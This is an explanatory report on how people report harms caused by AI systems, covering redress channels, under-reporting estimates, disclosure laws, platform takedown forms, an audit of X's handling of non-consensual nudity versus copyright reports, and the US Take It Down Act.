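# Who gets heard when reporting harms caused by AI systems

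## What a report of AI harm is and what it means to be heard

A report of AI harm is a statement, by a person or an organisation to someone able to act on it, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused harm or nearly caused it. For example, a bank's scoring software may refuse a loan because it has mixed up two customers. Students may use an image generator to make and share a nude picture of a girl at their school. Such a picture is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual image, real or AI-generated, that someone shares without the consent of the person shown. Whoever notices the harm then has to find a channel, which is any route by which a report reaches someone who can act on it.

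Suppose a man named Declan repairs bicycles in Cork and finds most of his customers through his page on a large social platform. He uploads a photograph of his daughter in a paddling pool. The platform's automated moderation, software that scans uploads for forbidden material, classes the picture as child sexual exploitation and closes his account within a minute. He has committed no crime, but he has lost his main source of customers and eleven years of photographs, and he does not know whether the platform has passed his name to the police.

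When Declan writes to ask for his account back, his report is also a complaint, because he wants something done for himself. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Complaint* entry reproduces a similar definition from the international quality standard ISO 9000, which defines a complaint as dissatisfaction expressed to an organisation where the speaker expects a response or resolution, openly or by implication. A neighbour who writes only to warn that the software flags family photographs has made a report but not a complaint.

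An incident is the single event behind the report, as a database or an official report records it, and the compilers of such records define it differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these definitions. The AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports that editors check, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to a harm on a fixed list, and classes those that could have done so as "hazards". The list, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and certain other legal protections, and harm to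 property, communities or the environment. The closure of Declan's account easily meets the first definition, but to meet the second he would have to argue that the platform had breached his rights or harmed his property.

Redress is the whole process of putting the harm right for Declan, including his chance to challenge the decision. A remedy is the concrete result, such as a restored account or a sum of money. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights similarly separate procedure from substance. The commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 25* lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, fines and guarantees of non-repetition among the forms a remedy can take.

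### Two purposes

Declan wants his account back, but his report could also help the company, its competitors or a regulator learn that the software mistakes family photographs for abuse. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from aviation to pesticides. They separated this kind of learning from accountability, meaning corrective action or penalties for those responsible. They found that systems rarely pursue both, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. Companies and their staff will voluntarily report their own mistakes only if they do not expect to be fined.

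Accountability is not quite the same as redress, since a regulator can fine the platform and leave Declan's account closed. Redress and learning also differ in how many cases need attention. An engineer needs perhaps fifty well-documented cases to learn that the classifier fails on paddling pools, and the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing. Redress requires attention to every case, because the ten-thousandth man still needs his account back. Learning from a sample also works only if the sample resembles the whole. If confident writers of English send most of the complaints, engineers will mostly fix the errors that affect those writers.

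### Where Declan can turn

Declan's obvious first step is the platform's own appeal form, which goes to an organisation that can reopen his account. The form is a formal queue, meaning a channel that an organisation officially provides and in which reports wait to be handled under stated rules. In the EU, some of those rules have legal force. The European Commission explains that under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform must tell Declan why it has restricted his account. Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, and Article 20(4) requires the platform to handle his complaint in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires services to take complaints from users they have warned, suspended or banned. The form's weakness is that the company reviews its own decision,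 and it will normally offer to restore his account but not to compensate him for lost custom.

If the platform refuses, the DSA provides a second formal route, the out-of-court dispute body. This certified, independent organisation reviews the platform's decision at no cost to the user. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the platform must engage with the process in good faith but is not bound by the body's decisions.

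A regulator can investigate the platform as a whole, but it may have no power to decide Declan's case. The *Digital Services Act* guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, at least addresses users whose accounts a platform has suspended. In the UK, he could fill in a complaint form at Ofcom, the communications regulator, but Ofcom's *Online complaints data*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, explains that it cannot respond to or investigate individual complaints and uses them for general insight. Ofcom's *Online safety complaints and TikTok* adds that the regulator "is not an Ombudsman service", meaning an official service that settles disputes for individuals. The FTC, the main US consumer regulator, gave fraud victims much the same notice on a page archived in December 2020. Australia has a telecommunications ombudsman, but according to Information Age's *Where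 can you complain when Big Tech ignores you*, the office has to turn away people with complaints about digital platforms.

A court or tribunal can order the platform to act or to pay. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traced the aftermath of 1,060 recorded AI incidents. It cites a Milan court that made Google pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. It also found that lawsuits are slow, legally complex and easier to bring for people with resources. In the US, Declan would probably have to rely on general law such as contract or defamation. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined a collection of US AI policy documents and found none in force that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to get its error corrected.

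An incident database can put the case on the public record, where researchers may find it, but it cannot reopen the account. Wei and Heim doubt that databases alone can do more for accountability than raise public awareness, and Perset and colleagues' framework for the OECD includes no guidance on corrective action.

The other routes are forms of escalation, which means getting a report past the formal queue through the press, social media, a politician or an insider. A journalist can bring Declan's case to the attention of the platform's executives and connect it with similar cases, but chooses which stories to pursue and has no power over the outcome. Declan might also have to have his name printed beside the accusation. In examples given by Xiao and colleagues, the South Korean government investigated the messaging service Telegram after Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in the country's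 schools, but a violence-analytics system at the Rikers Island jail stayed in use after the news organisation ProPublica exposed it. A politician can write to the company, question the regulator and, given time, change the law, but nobody is bound by the letter. Someone Declan knows at the company may be able to find his file and show it to the right colleague the same afternoon, but most people don't have such a contact.

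### The ladder of results

"Heard" can mean any of five things, each worth more to Declan or to others than the one before.

1. Acknowledged: the platform confirms that it has his complaint, if only by automatic email.
2. Read by someone with power to act: a person who could reopen the account looks at the photograph.
3. Decided on the merits: that person judges whether the picture breaks the rules and gives a reason.
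4. Remedied: Declan gets his account back, and perhaps an apology or money.
5. Followed by a change to the system: the company corrects the classifier, and the next father's photograph passes.

Xiao and colleagues come nearest to counting how far reports get. They used a language model to sort the responses to their 1,060 incidents, and it matched human coders on 87% of a test sample. They found some acknowledgement in 54% of incidents, an investigation or lawsuit in 47%, a penalty or compensation in 15%, and a reform such as a redesign, a withdrawal or a new law in 28%. Their categories fit the five rungs only roughly. A company's denial counts as acknowledgement, and a fine counts as remedy even though the money does not go to the victim. Compensation appeared in 65 cases, about 6%. They class the removal of harmful content as reform, though for the person pictured it is the remedy. The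 incidents come mainly from news coverage, so refunds made quietly and complaints quietly ignored would be missing.

Reforms are more common than remedies in these figures, so a company may fix its software and leave the person who exposed the fault with nothing. Ofcom's complaint form is designed this way, since complaints can inform the regulator's view of a platform but the people who make them get no individual reply.

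The DSA's dispute bodies have the opposite problem. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights, a body based in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but whether complainants got what they had asked for depended on the platform. They did in 69% of cases at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn, but in under 7% at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was expected to hand over, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of those went to the complainant by default. Such a ruling would establish that the platform had failed to answer Declan, but not that his photograph was innocent. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms err, though the Meta figure also reflects badly on User Rights.

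### Where reports are lost

All this concerns people who got as far as complaining. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a report must pass to reach a public incident database. The first five apply, with small changes, to any channel, while the sixth, whether an event meets a database's definition, matters mainly to databases. The first is detection. Declan must notice the harm, which is easy when an account vanishes and hard when software shows his page to fewer people. The second is attribution. He must realise that an automated system made the decision, or he may blame a malicious customer. The third is recording, which requires that evidence survives. A platform that closes his account may also cut off his access to the photograph and the notice. The fourth is disclosure. He must tell someone, and a man accused of abusing children may prefer to tell nobody. The fifth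 is capture, where the channel must accept the report as within its remit. User Rights declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, or almost half.

Each stage can lose only the harms that got through the earlier ones, so the losses multiply. If p₁ is the share of harms that people detect, p₂ the share of detected harms that they attribute to AI, and so on, the share that arrives is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. Suppose, for illustration, that every stage keeps half. Of 1,000 harms, about 31 arrive, or 3%. Making one stage perfect would only double that share, to about 6%. Modest advantages at each stage also grow into a large one. If better-placed people keep 70% at every stage, about 17% of their harms arrive, more than five times the share for others. Mengesha and colleagues likewise write that biases in what databases capture "compound multiplicatively".

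### Who rations the attention

Even after such losses, more reports arrive than anyone can read with care. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions inside the platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a private tally of the platforms' own filings, counted 45.3 million internal complaints with a stated outcome in the second half of 2025. At five minutes per complaint, and 900 working hours per person in half a year, reviewing them would occupy about 4,200 people full time. An hour is not long to review an accusation of child abuse, but at an hour per complaint the work would take about 50,000 people. Independent review is rarer still. In the same half-year, the out-of-court bodies received 14,989 disputes, roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints.

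Not every report can get full attention, so somebody decides which ones are looked at first, later or never. This is triage, even if nobody has written down the rule. A company can take complaints in order of arrival, put the gravest harms first, or start with the decisions its software was least sure of. It can leave most complaints to other software. It can also, without choosing to, look hardest at those a newspaper or a minister's office has asked about. The fairness of a reporting channel depends on which of these rules it follows.

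There are two competing claims about how people get heard. The first is that formal queues work, so a person with a good case who fills in the form will usually get a proper decision and, if the platform was wrong, a remedy. In support of this, the Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of those 165 million decisions, or nearly 50 million. The second is that serious or awkward cases move only through escalation, when someone outside the queue pushes. This is supported by cases in which wrongly banned users got their accounts back only after publicity.

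Neither reversal rates nor publicised rescues can settle who gets heard. A reversal rate counts the mistakes a platform corrected, but not those it upheld or those nobody appealed. Publicised rescues leave out people who went to the press without success and people whose reports were resolved through the ordinary queue. The most direct test is a matched audit, in which researchers submit reports that differ in only one way, such as the same appeal with and without a journalist's enquiry, and see whether the result changes. Without such an audit, the people being compared differ in other ways too. For example, someone with a relative at the platform may well have also written a better appeal.

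## Who files a report at all

Both claims concern people who have already reported a harm, and most people who suffer one never do. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, matched complaints to lists of victims in nine US consumer-fraud cases. In the largest, a company took roughly $40 to $90 from each of 12.3 million customers, and the authorities received 4,271 complaints, about one for every 2,900 victims. In the case with the highest rate, victims had lost about $2,800 each, and one in seven complained. These cases did not involve AI harms, and some victims will have complained only to the company. But the victims' losses showed on bank statements, which made them easier to notice than a low score from a screening program.

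### From injury to claim

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes three steps that lead to a dispute. In naming, a person comes to see an experience as an injury. In blaming, she holds someone responsible and believes that something could be done about it. In claiming, she complains to whoever she blames and asks for a remedy. If they refuse, or stall in a way she takes as refusal, she has a dispute. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and assumed they would have trouble breathing after ten years. The workers named the injury when they began to see their breathing as a problem, and moved to blaming when they held the employer or the manufacturer responsible.

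Felstiner and his co-authors argued that most cases drop out early, and that naming may matter more than any later step. It is also the hardest step to study, because asking workers about their symptoms may make them notice the disease. Felstiner's team suspected, without measuring it, that reforms such as small claims courts could widen inequality, since these help only people who already know they have a claim. Similarly, a better appeal form does not help someone who has not realised that she was harmed.

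Between naming and blaming, someone harmed by AI must also get through the attribution filter that Mengesha and colleagues describe. A job applicant whose CV was rejected by a program may blame the recruiter, and her complaint will then look like an ordinary one about recruitment. Or she may blame her own CV and not complain at all. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) describes the same reaction among victims of pyramid schemes, who blame their losses on their own lack of ability.

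Once she blames someone, she still has to find a channel and decide it is worth using. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that a dissatisfied customer can either leave (exit) or complain (voice). Leaving often takes less effort, so a company may hear least from the customers who can most easily go elsewhere. Raval cites a study of tweets to US airlines that found more complaints where customers had fewer airlines to choose from. People harmed by AI often cannot leave. An applicant does not choose the employer's software, and Declan could join another platform, but his customers would not follow him.

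Complaining takes time, and much of the benefit goes to strangers whom the company will treat better later. It can also look risky, and the complaint channel can add to that fear. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) objected to a new warning on the complaint pages of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. The warning is that a complaint about a credit report may be unlawful if the person has not first disputed the report with the credit bureau. The association points out that no law requires this step. People had already taken it in about 85% of the relevant complaints in 2025.

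### Estimating the problems that nobody reported

The people who run a reporting channel see only the reports, not the harms themselves. For example, New York's 311 service takes residents' requests to fix things like potholes and fallen trees. If Queens sends few reports of dangerous trees, it may have few dangerous trees, or its residents may be slow to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found a way to tell these apart by using duplicate reports of the same tree from different residents, in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*.

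They assume that once a tree falls, reports about it arrive at random but at a steady average rate, λ per day, until the city deals with it. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody knows when the tree fell, and trees that nobody reported are missing from the data. But a first report proves that the tree exists, so the researchers start the clock there. They count the further reports that arrive before the city inspects or repairs the tree, or before 100 days have passed, and divide by the time on the clock:

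λ = further reports ÷ days between the first report and the end of the count

Suppose ten trees fall in each of two districts and the city inspects every tree ten days after the first report, giving 100 days of counting in each district. The first district sends 40 further reports, so λ is 0.4 and the average wait is two and a half days. The second sends ten, so λ is 0.1 and the average wait is ten days. If 30 trees had fallen in the second district instead, it would have sent about 30 further reports over 300 days. The estimated wait would still be ten days, because reports and days of counting both increase in proportion to the number of trees. The second district would also have sent more reports in total than the first, 60 against 50, while taking four times as long on average to report each tree.

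The full model also accounts for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the many problems that never get a second report. Liu and colleagues fitted it to requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. They estimated that a serious hazard took an average of 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Illegal damage to a tree took 16 and 31 days, and problems with roots, sewers or pavements took 111 and 221. Their coefficients imply that Staten Island's reporting rate is about 82% of Manhattan's, the Bronx's 61%, Queens's 50% and Brooklyn's 44%. Between smaller areas, reporting rates differ by up to a factor of three.

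Residents report faster in areas with more white residents, more graduates and higher incomes, but poverty does not explain all of the difference. The Bronx, the city's poorest borough, reports faster than Queens or Brooklyn but then waits longer for repairs. For the most dangerous trees, the median time from fall to repair was within two days in Manhattan and within 14 in Queens. The parks department sets priorities partly by how early and how often a tree is reported, so a slow-reporting neighbourhood would wait longer even if staff treated every report alike.

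The researchers checked the method against Tropical Storm Isaias, which struck on a known afternoon in August 2020. Their estimated delays correlated strongly with the real ones when averaged over similar incidents (0.88), but only weakly for individual trees (0.20). The method can therefore compare neighbourhoods, but it gives little information about any single tree.

It carries over to AI only where several people independently encounter the same problem, such as a fake video in a public feed or a chatbot that gives many users the same dangerous advice. Only Declan sees that his account has gone, so there are no duplicates to count. Private problems need other methods, and *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) develops some for New York flats without heating or hot water. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*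 (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses the fact that neighbouring areas tend to have the same problems, so an area with no reports among many with reports suggests under-reporting. This correction gave non-white and lower-income residents a fairer allocation of inspections.

### Who complains about banks

US financial complaints don't follow the pattern in the tree data, where poor and minority areas filed less. According to the CFPB's *County-level demographic overview of consumer complaints* (2021), counties where minorities make up 61% to 80% of residents sent 275.7 complaints per 100,000 people in 2020, compared with 62.9 in counties where they make up 20% or less. About three quarters of that gap comes from complaints about credit reports, which lenders use to judge borrowers.

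The CFPB's *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) used smaller areas and counted people instead of complaints, so that a person who complained repeatedly would not be counted many times. Neighbourhoods that are almost entirely Black had nearly 2.4 complainants per 1,000 residents, double the rate in neighbourhoods where about 5% of residents are Black. Neighbourhoods that are 95% Hispanic had about half the rate of those with the fewest Hispanic residents. By income, the rate was about 1.3 complainants per 1,000 residents in the poorest areas, 1.0 in middle-income areas and 1.2 in rich ones. Credit reporting was a problem for 55% of complainants in poorer areas and 42% in richer ones, while taking out a loan was a problem for 5% and 8% respectively.

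A high complaint rate may reflect a greater readiness to complain as well as worse treatment. In *Color and Credit*, Begley and Purnanandam (2017) studied about 170,000 mortgage complaints to the CFPB from 2012 to 2016. They found more complaints from areas with lower incomes, less education and especially larger minority populations, and concluded that banks serve these areas worse. The result held when they allowed for each area's complaints to the US communications regulator, a check meant to rule out a general habit of complaining. But an area's habits with one agency are a poor guide to its habits with another, which weakens this check. Raval analysed 7.1 million complaints to many bodies and found that heavily Black areas and areas with many graduates turn to the CFPB far more than to the FTC. The effect of income is also unsettled. Another analysis of CFPB complaints from the same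 five years, which allowed for home values and mortgage debt, found more mortgage complaints from richer areas.

That analysis also found slightly more complaints about ordinary mortgages, credit cards and debt collection in areas with a legal aid office, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes. For ordinary mortgages the difference was 0.4%, and areas with a government-backed housing advice programme filed 0.8% more. Advisers can file for their clients or show them the form, so a causal link is plausible. But the differences are small, the analysis found none for subprime mortgages, and offices may open where residents are already better organised.

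A filing rate cannot show need, because it combines two quantities:

complaints per resident = harms per resident × share of harms that people report

An area with 20 harms per 1,000 people and an area with five both have one complaint per 1,000 if 5% of harms lead to a complaint in the first and 20% in the second. Raval used lists of victims to measure how often victims complain. Complaints per victim fell by 61% as the Black share of an area's residents went from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the Hispanic share. Heavily Black areas had only a slightly higher complaint rate than other areas, but after he corrected for the difference in reporting, their estimated fraud rate was more than three times as high.

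The gap was about the same whether victims had lost tens of dollars or thousands. Raval took this as evidence against the explanation that victims didn't know where to complain, since people who lose thousands have a strong reason to find out. He thinks lower trust in society generally is a more likely cause. But he knew only where victims lived, not their race, and fraud is only one kind of harm. A filing rate also can't establish fairness. It may rise because a company treats people worse or because a regulator has explained its form well, and it doesn't measure how staff handle complaints.

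### When software makes the decision

Harms from AI can be harder to identify than a fallen tree or a missing payment, and some are too small for any one person to notice. Suppose a screening tool cuts a group's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. Someone who sends 20 applications can expect 1.6 interviews instead of two, and would put the difference down to bad luck. Over 100,000 applications, the group loses 2,000 interviews, but only someone with records for the whole group could notice.

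Many people harmed by an AI system are not its users. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video may have no account with the image generator or the site hosting the video, and many complaint forms require a login. The UK's Online Safety Act partly addresses this by letting some non-users complain about a service, including people depicted in its content. Children can report some harms without an adult. A girl whose classmates have made a nude picture of her can report it through Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or through Report Remove, a similar service in the UK. But she has to know the service exists, and she may be too ashamed or frightened to use it. If the case reaches an incident database, an adult will probably have written the account.

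### Duties to tell people

A legal duty to tell people about AI can at least reveal hidden decisions. Since 2018 the EU's data protection law has required organisations to tell people when software alone makes decisions about them that have legal or similarly serious effects. The law is less clear about what organisations must disclose when an employee approves the software's recommendation. Under the DSA, a platform that restricts an account must disclose any use of automation in the decision, so Declan should at least learn that software flagged his photograph.

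The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, goes further, but the duty that would help most has not begun. Under Article 50, people who talk to a chatbot must be able to tell that it is a machine, a duty that Tech Jacks Solutions dated from 2 August 2026. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Article 26 duty was also due to start on 2 August, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

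Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. This right has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so the right's reach is doubtful until December 2027. People must also request the explanation, and someone who does not know that an AI system was involved has no reason to do so.

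New York City has more experience with such a duty. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using certain automated hiring tools. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audits and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing notice may mean that an employer broke the law or that it uses no covered tool.

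The city department responsible relied almost entirely on complaints to enforce the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports, citing an audit by the New York State Comptroller, that the department received two complaints in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls about the law to 311, and operators sent three quarters of them to the wrong place. Another reason for the low number is that applicants often do not know an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Employers obeying the law probably doesn't explain it, because the department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 in the same companies.

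Most people do not challenge a refusal, even when they know about it and have been told how. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own scheme, must tell patients how to appeal when they refuse to approve a treatment. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, the plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7% of those in full or in part. The figures do not separate refusals that software helped to make from the rest. People who appeal probably have stronger cases and more help from their doctors, so the other 2.8 million refusals would be overturned less often. But if one in four of them was wrong, about 700,000 mistaken refusals went unchallenged, more than twice as many as were corrected on appeal.

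## Reporting to the platform: takedown requests and appeals

The platform is the obvious place to report something that happened on it, because it can remove a picture or reopen an account the same day. A girl whose classmates have posted a fake nude of her files a takedown request, while Declan files an appeal to get his account back. Both reports go through much the same steps, and at each step the company makes a choice that affects how much attention they get.

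### From the form to the last appeal

The company first chooses where to put the form and who can open it. If the form is behind a login, the girl needs an account to use it, and Declan may need the account he has lost. A bad choice is hard for the company to notice, because the only sign is that few reports arrive.

The user then picks a category from a menu. The company decides what the menu offers and which team or software handles each choice. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, note that the DSA's system of notices often leaves users without legal training to classify illegal content. If the menu is poorly designed, reports of the same harm end up in different categories and get different results.

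Software usually screens the report next, and the company chooses how certain the software must be before it acts without a person. This choice trades precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rules, against recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software flags. Trujillo and colleagues collected both measures from the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, which cover moderation software in general, not only the screening of users' reports. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so its software missed nearly half of the rule-breaking items. If the same precision held for all 172 million actions Facebook took on its own initiative in those six months, about 7 million of them were mistakes.

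YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and an accuracy of almost 99%. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software classifies correctly, which makes it a poor measure when rule-breaking is rare. If ten videos in 1,000 break the rules, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

The company then decides which reports a person reviews and for how many minutes. A decision that arrives faster than anyone could have looked at the photograph is one sign that the company chose badly. Public records are not much help in checking whether a person reviewed a report. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual even though it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but labelled no individual decision as fully automated.

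After the company decides, it chooses how much to explain. Trujillo and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that platforms mostly cite their terms of service without naming the rule. It is hard for Declan to argue that a paddling pool is within the rules if he does not know which rule the company means.

When a user appeals, the company can have a new person review the case or run the same software again. The same software will probably give the same answer about the same photograph, whatever the user writes in the appeal. A company can check for this problem by comparing how often appeals succeed with and without new evidence. In the EU, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions and forbids platforms to make them by automated means alone. Some users whose appeals fail turn to the press, as people whom Meta had wrongly banned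 did in 2025. A few users avoid the queue altogether because they are on a list for special review or know someone on the staff.

### A test of two forms

The category a user chooses for a report can matter more than anything they write in it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, a 2024 preprint that the computing conference CSCW published in October 2026. They used AI to generate nude photographs of five fictional women, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five photographs from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

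The researchers then reported the posts in the names of the invented women. They reported 25 posts, from five of the accounts, on X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 on its form for copyright infringement. Writing as each woman, they said on the nudity form that the photo showed her and on the copyright form that she owned it. On both forms they added that she did not consent to the post and wanted X to remove it immediately. They filed a separate report for each post and watched the posts for three weeks.

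X removed all 25 of the images reported for copyright within 25 hours. The fastest removal took about 13 hours, and the average was 20. X did not respond to the reports of non-consensual nudity and removed none of those 25 images. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group. X's own policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of the original poster of non-consensual nudity, but the five accounts in the nudity group received no warning.

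The sample of fifty posts is small, and the effective sample may be smaller. In the copyright group, images of the same woman disappeared within minutes of each other, so X probably handled each woman's reports as a batch. The 25 removals would then reflect only five decisions. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. If X was going to act on five of the ten batches regardless of which form was used, there are 252 ways to pick the five, and only one is exactly the copyright group.

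The two sets of reports also differed in ways other than category. X required an official identity document on the nudity form but not on the copyright form. An invented woman has no genuine document, so X might have set her reports aside for a reason that would not apply to a real victim. The copyright message was longer because a short one had failed in a trial run, although X did reply to ask for more information. The researchers filed the copyright reports about a week later than the others. The posts averaged only eight views, whereas real victims' images often spread much further. If X ranks nudity reports by views, these reports would have come near the bottom.

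The audit therefore can't show what share of real nudity reports X ignored in 2024, and it covers no other platform. All five women looked white and about 25 to 35 years old, which the researchers chose to keep bias out of the comparison, so the audit can't show whether X treats victims of different races or ages alike. It does show that X could remove these images within a day but left the same images up for three weeks when they were reported on the other form.

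### What a platform risks by doing nothing

The most likely reason for the gap is legal liability. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. A website that ignores the notice loses that protection, and the damages can be very large. For most other content, Section 230, another US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. In 2024, X risked liability if it ignored a copyright notice, but no federal law required it to act on a report of non-consensual nudity.

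Lack of staff is a weaker explanation. X receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and still handled the test claims within a day, so it evidently finds the capacity for reports that could cost it money. X can't have checked these claims very hard, because it granted every one even though the women making them did not exist and nobody had taken the photographs. This weakens another possible explanation, that copyright claims are easier to check because the owner has to supply a link to the original.

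In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan article, lead researcher Qiwei Li draws the same conclusion, that X responds to legal pressure rather than to its own policies. This remains an inference because the audit varied the form and not the law, but the differences between the two forms are what one would expect from a company that fears one kind of claim and not the other.

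### Who can use copyright

Most victims can't validly use the copyright form, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. A woman can claim a selfie, but not a picture that her former partner took or a hidden camera recorded. She also doesn't own the copyright in an AI-generated image of herself, so the girl whose classmates made a fake nude of her would have no valid claim, even though X granted 25 claims of that kind in the test.

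People who own the copyright to an image must give their full name and street address on X's copyright form. X passes these details on to the person who posted the picture, who may be an abuser they are trying to get away from.

Copyright takedown requests for non-consensual intimate images come mostly from the people copyright was meant for, those protecting commercial work. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied such requests in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices at Harvard. Of the 1,564 recent notices it followed, 1,514 concerned commercial material, such as videos copied from performers' paid pages, and only 50 concerned private images. Of about 54,000 notices since 2012, only about 2,000 concerned private images.

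The companion paper also shows that liability does not work equally well on every website. Hosts removed only 4% of the links within 48 hours of the notice, and more than half were still up after 61 days. But these notices went to Google, to have links removed from its search results, and the researchers could not tell whether the victims had also contacted the hosts. Some hosts may have been slow only because nobody had asked them to remove the images. Google took a median of more than 11 days to drop a link, though it removed 87% of links to private images within a week, compared with 31% of links to commercial ones.

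Twelve of the 13 sites that attracted the most notices about private images were outside the country's 2,500 most visited sites, though even the least visited had more than a million visits a month. A large company with offices, advertisers and assets in the US has much more to lose from a lawsuit than a site whose owner nobody can find.

### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have faced a similar risk under US law if they ignore a report of intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires them to give people a clear way to request removal. (A separate reporting service for children has the same name.) The FTC, which enforces the removal duty, said in a warning letter that platforms must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

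The Act covers real and AI-generated images of adults and children. A request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The person does not have to have taken the picture, which fills the main gap in the copyright route. The Act's rule on copies fills another. When Li's team reported one of two identical posts on X, the other stayed up, even when both came from the same account.

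The Take It Down Act applies to public platforms built around user posts and to sites devoted to nonconsensual intimate images. It exempts email services and internet providers. Branum (2025) warned in *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* that the Act's ambiguous wording would give companies wide latitude in how to comply.

The news site Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May it had found some way to report AI-generated nudes at every one except Apple's App Store. The option was sometimes hard to find. Bluesky put it under "Adult content", and Instagram mentioned its detailed form in a small note at the bottom of a screen. On Snapchat, the testers tried three menus without finding an option for deepfakes. At five of the 16 they found no link for people without an account, although two of those companies promised one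 from 19 May. A review at Cornell Tech found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results.

Indicator tested only the reporting forms, not what happens after a report is submitted. X passed, with an option in its app that names the Act, but it also had a working nudity form in 2024. Repeating the audit under the new law would show whether the threat of a fine has led to nudity reports being handled as quickly as copyright notices.

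There is little public evidence on compliance yet, and the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they act. The FTC (2026) has opened a website where victims can report a platform that fails to respond. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September guide, directs people there once 48 hours have passed. The FTC also wrote to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes, to warn that the companies appeared to have no removal process.

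The harsher measures have come under the Act's criminal provisions, which make it an offence to publish such images. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, reports that the government seized two deepfake sites and that a man pleaded guilty in April to publishing AI-generated images. Neither case shows how a large platform handles a routine takedown request from a girl.

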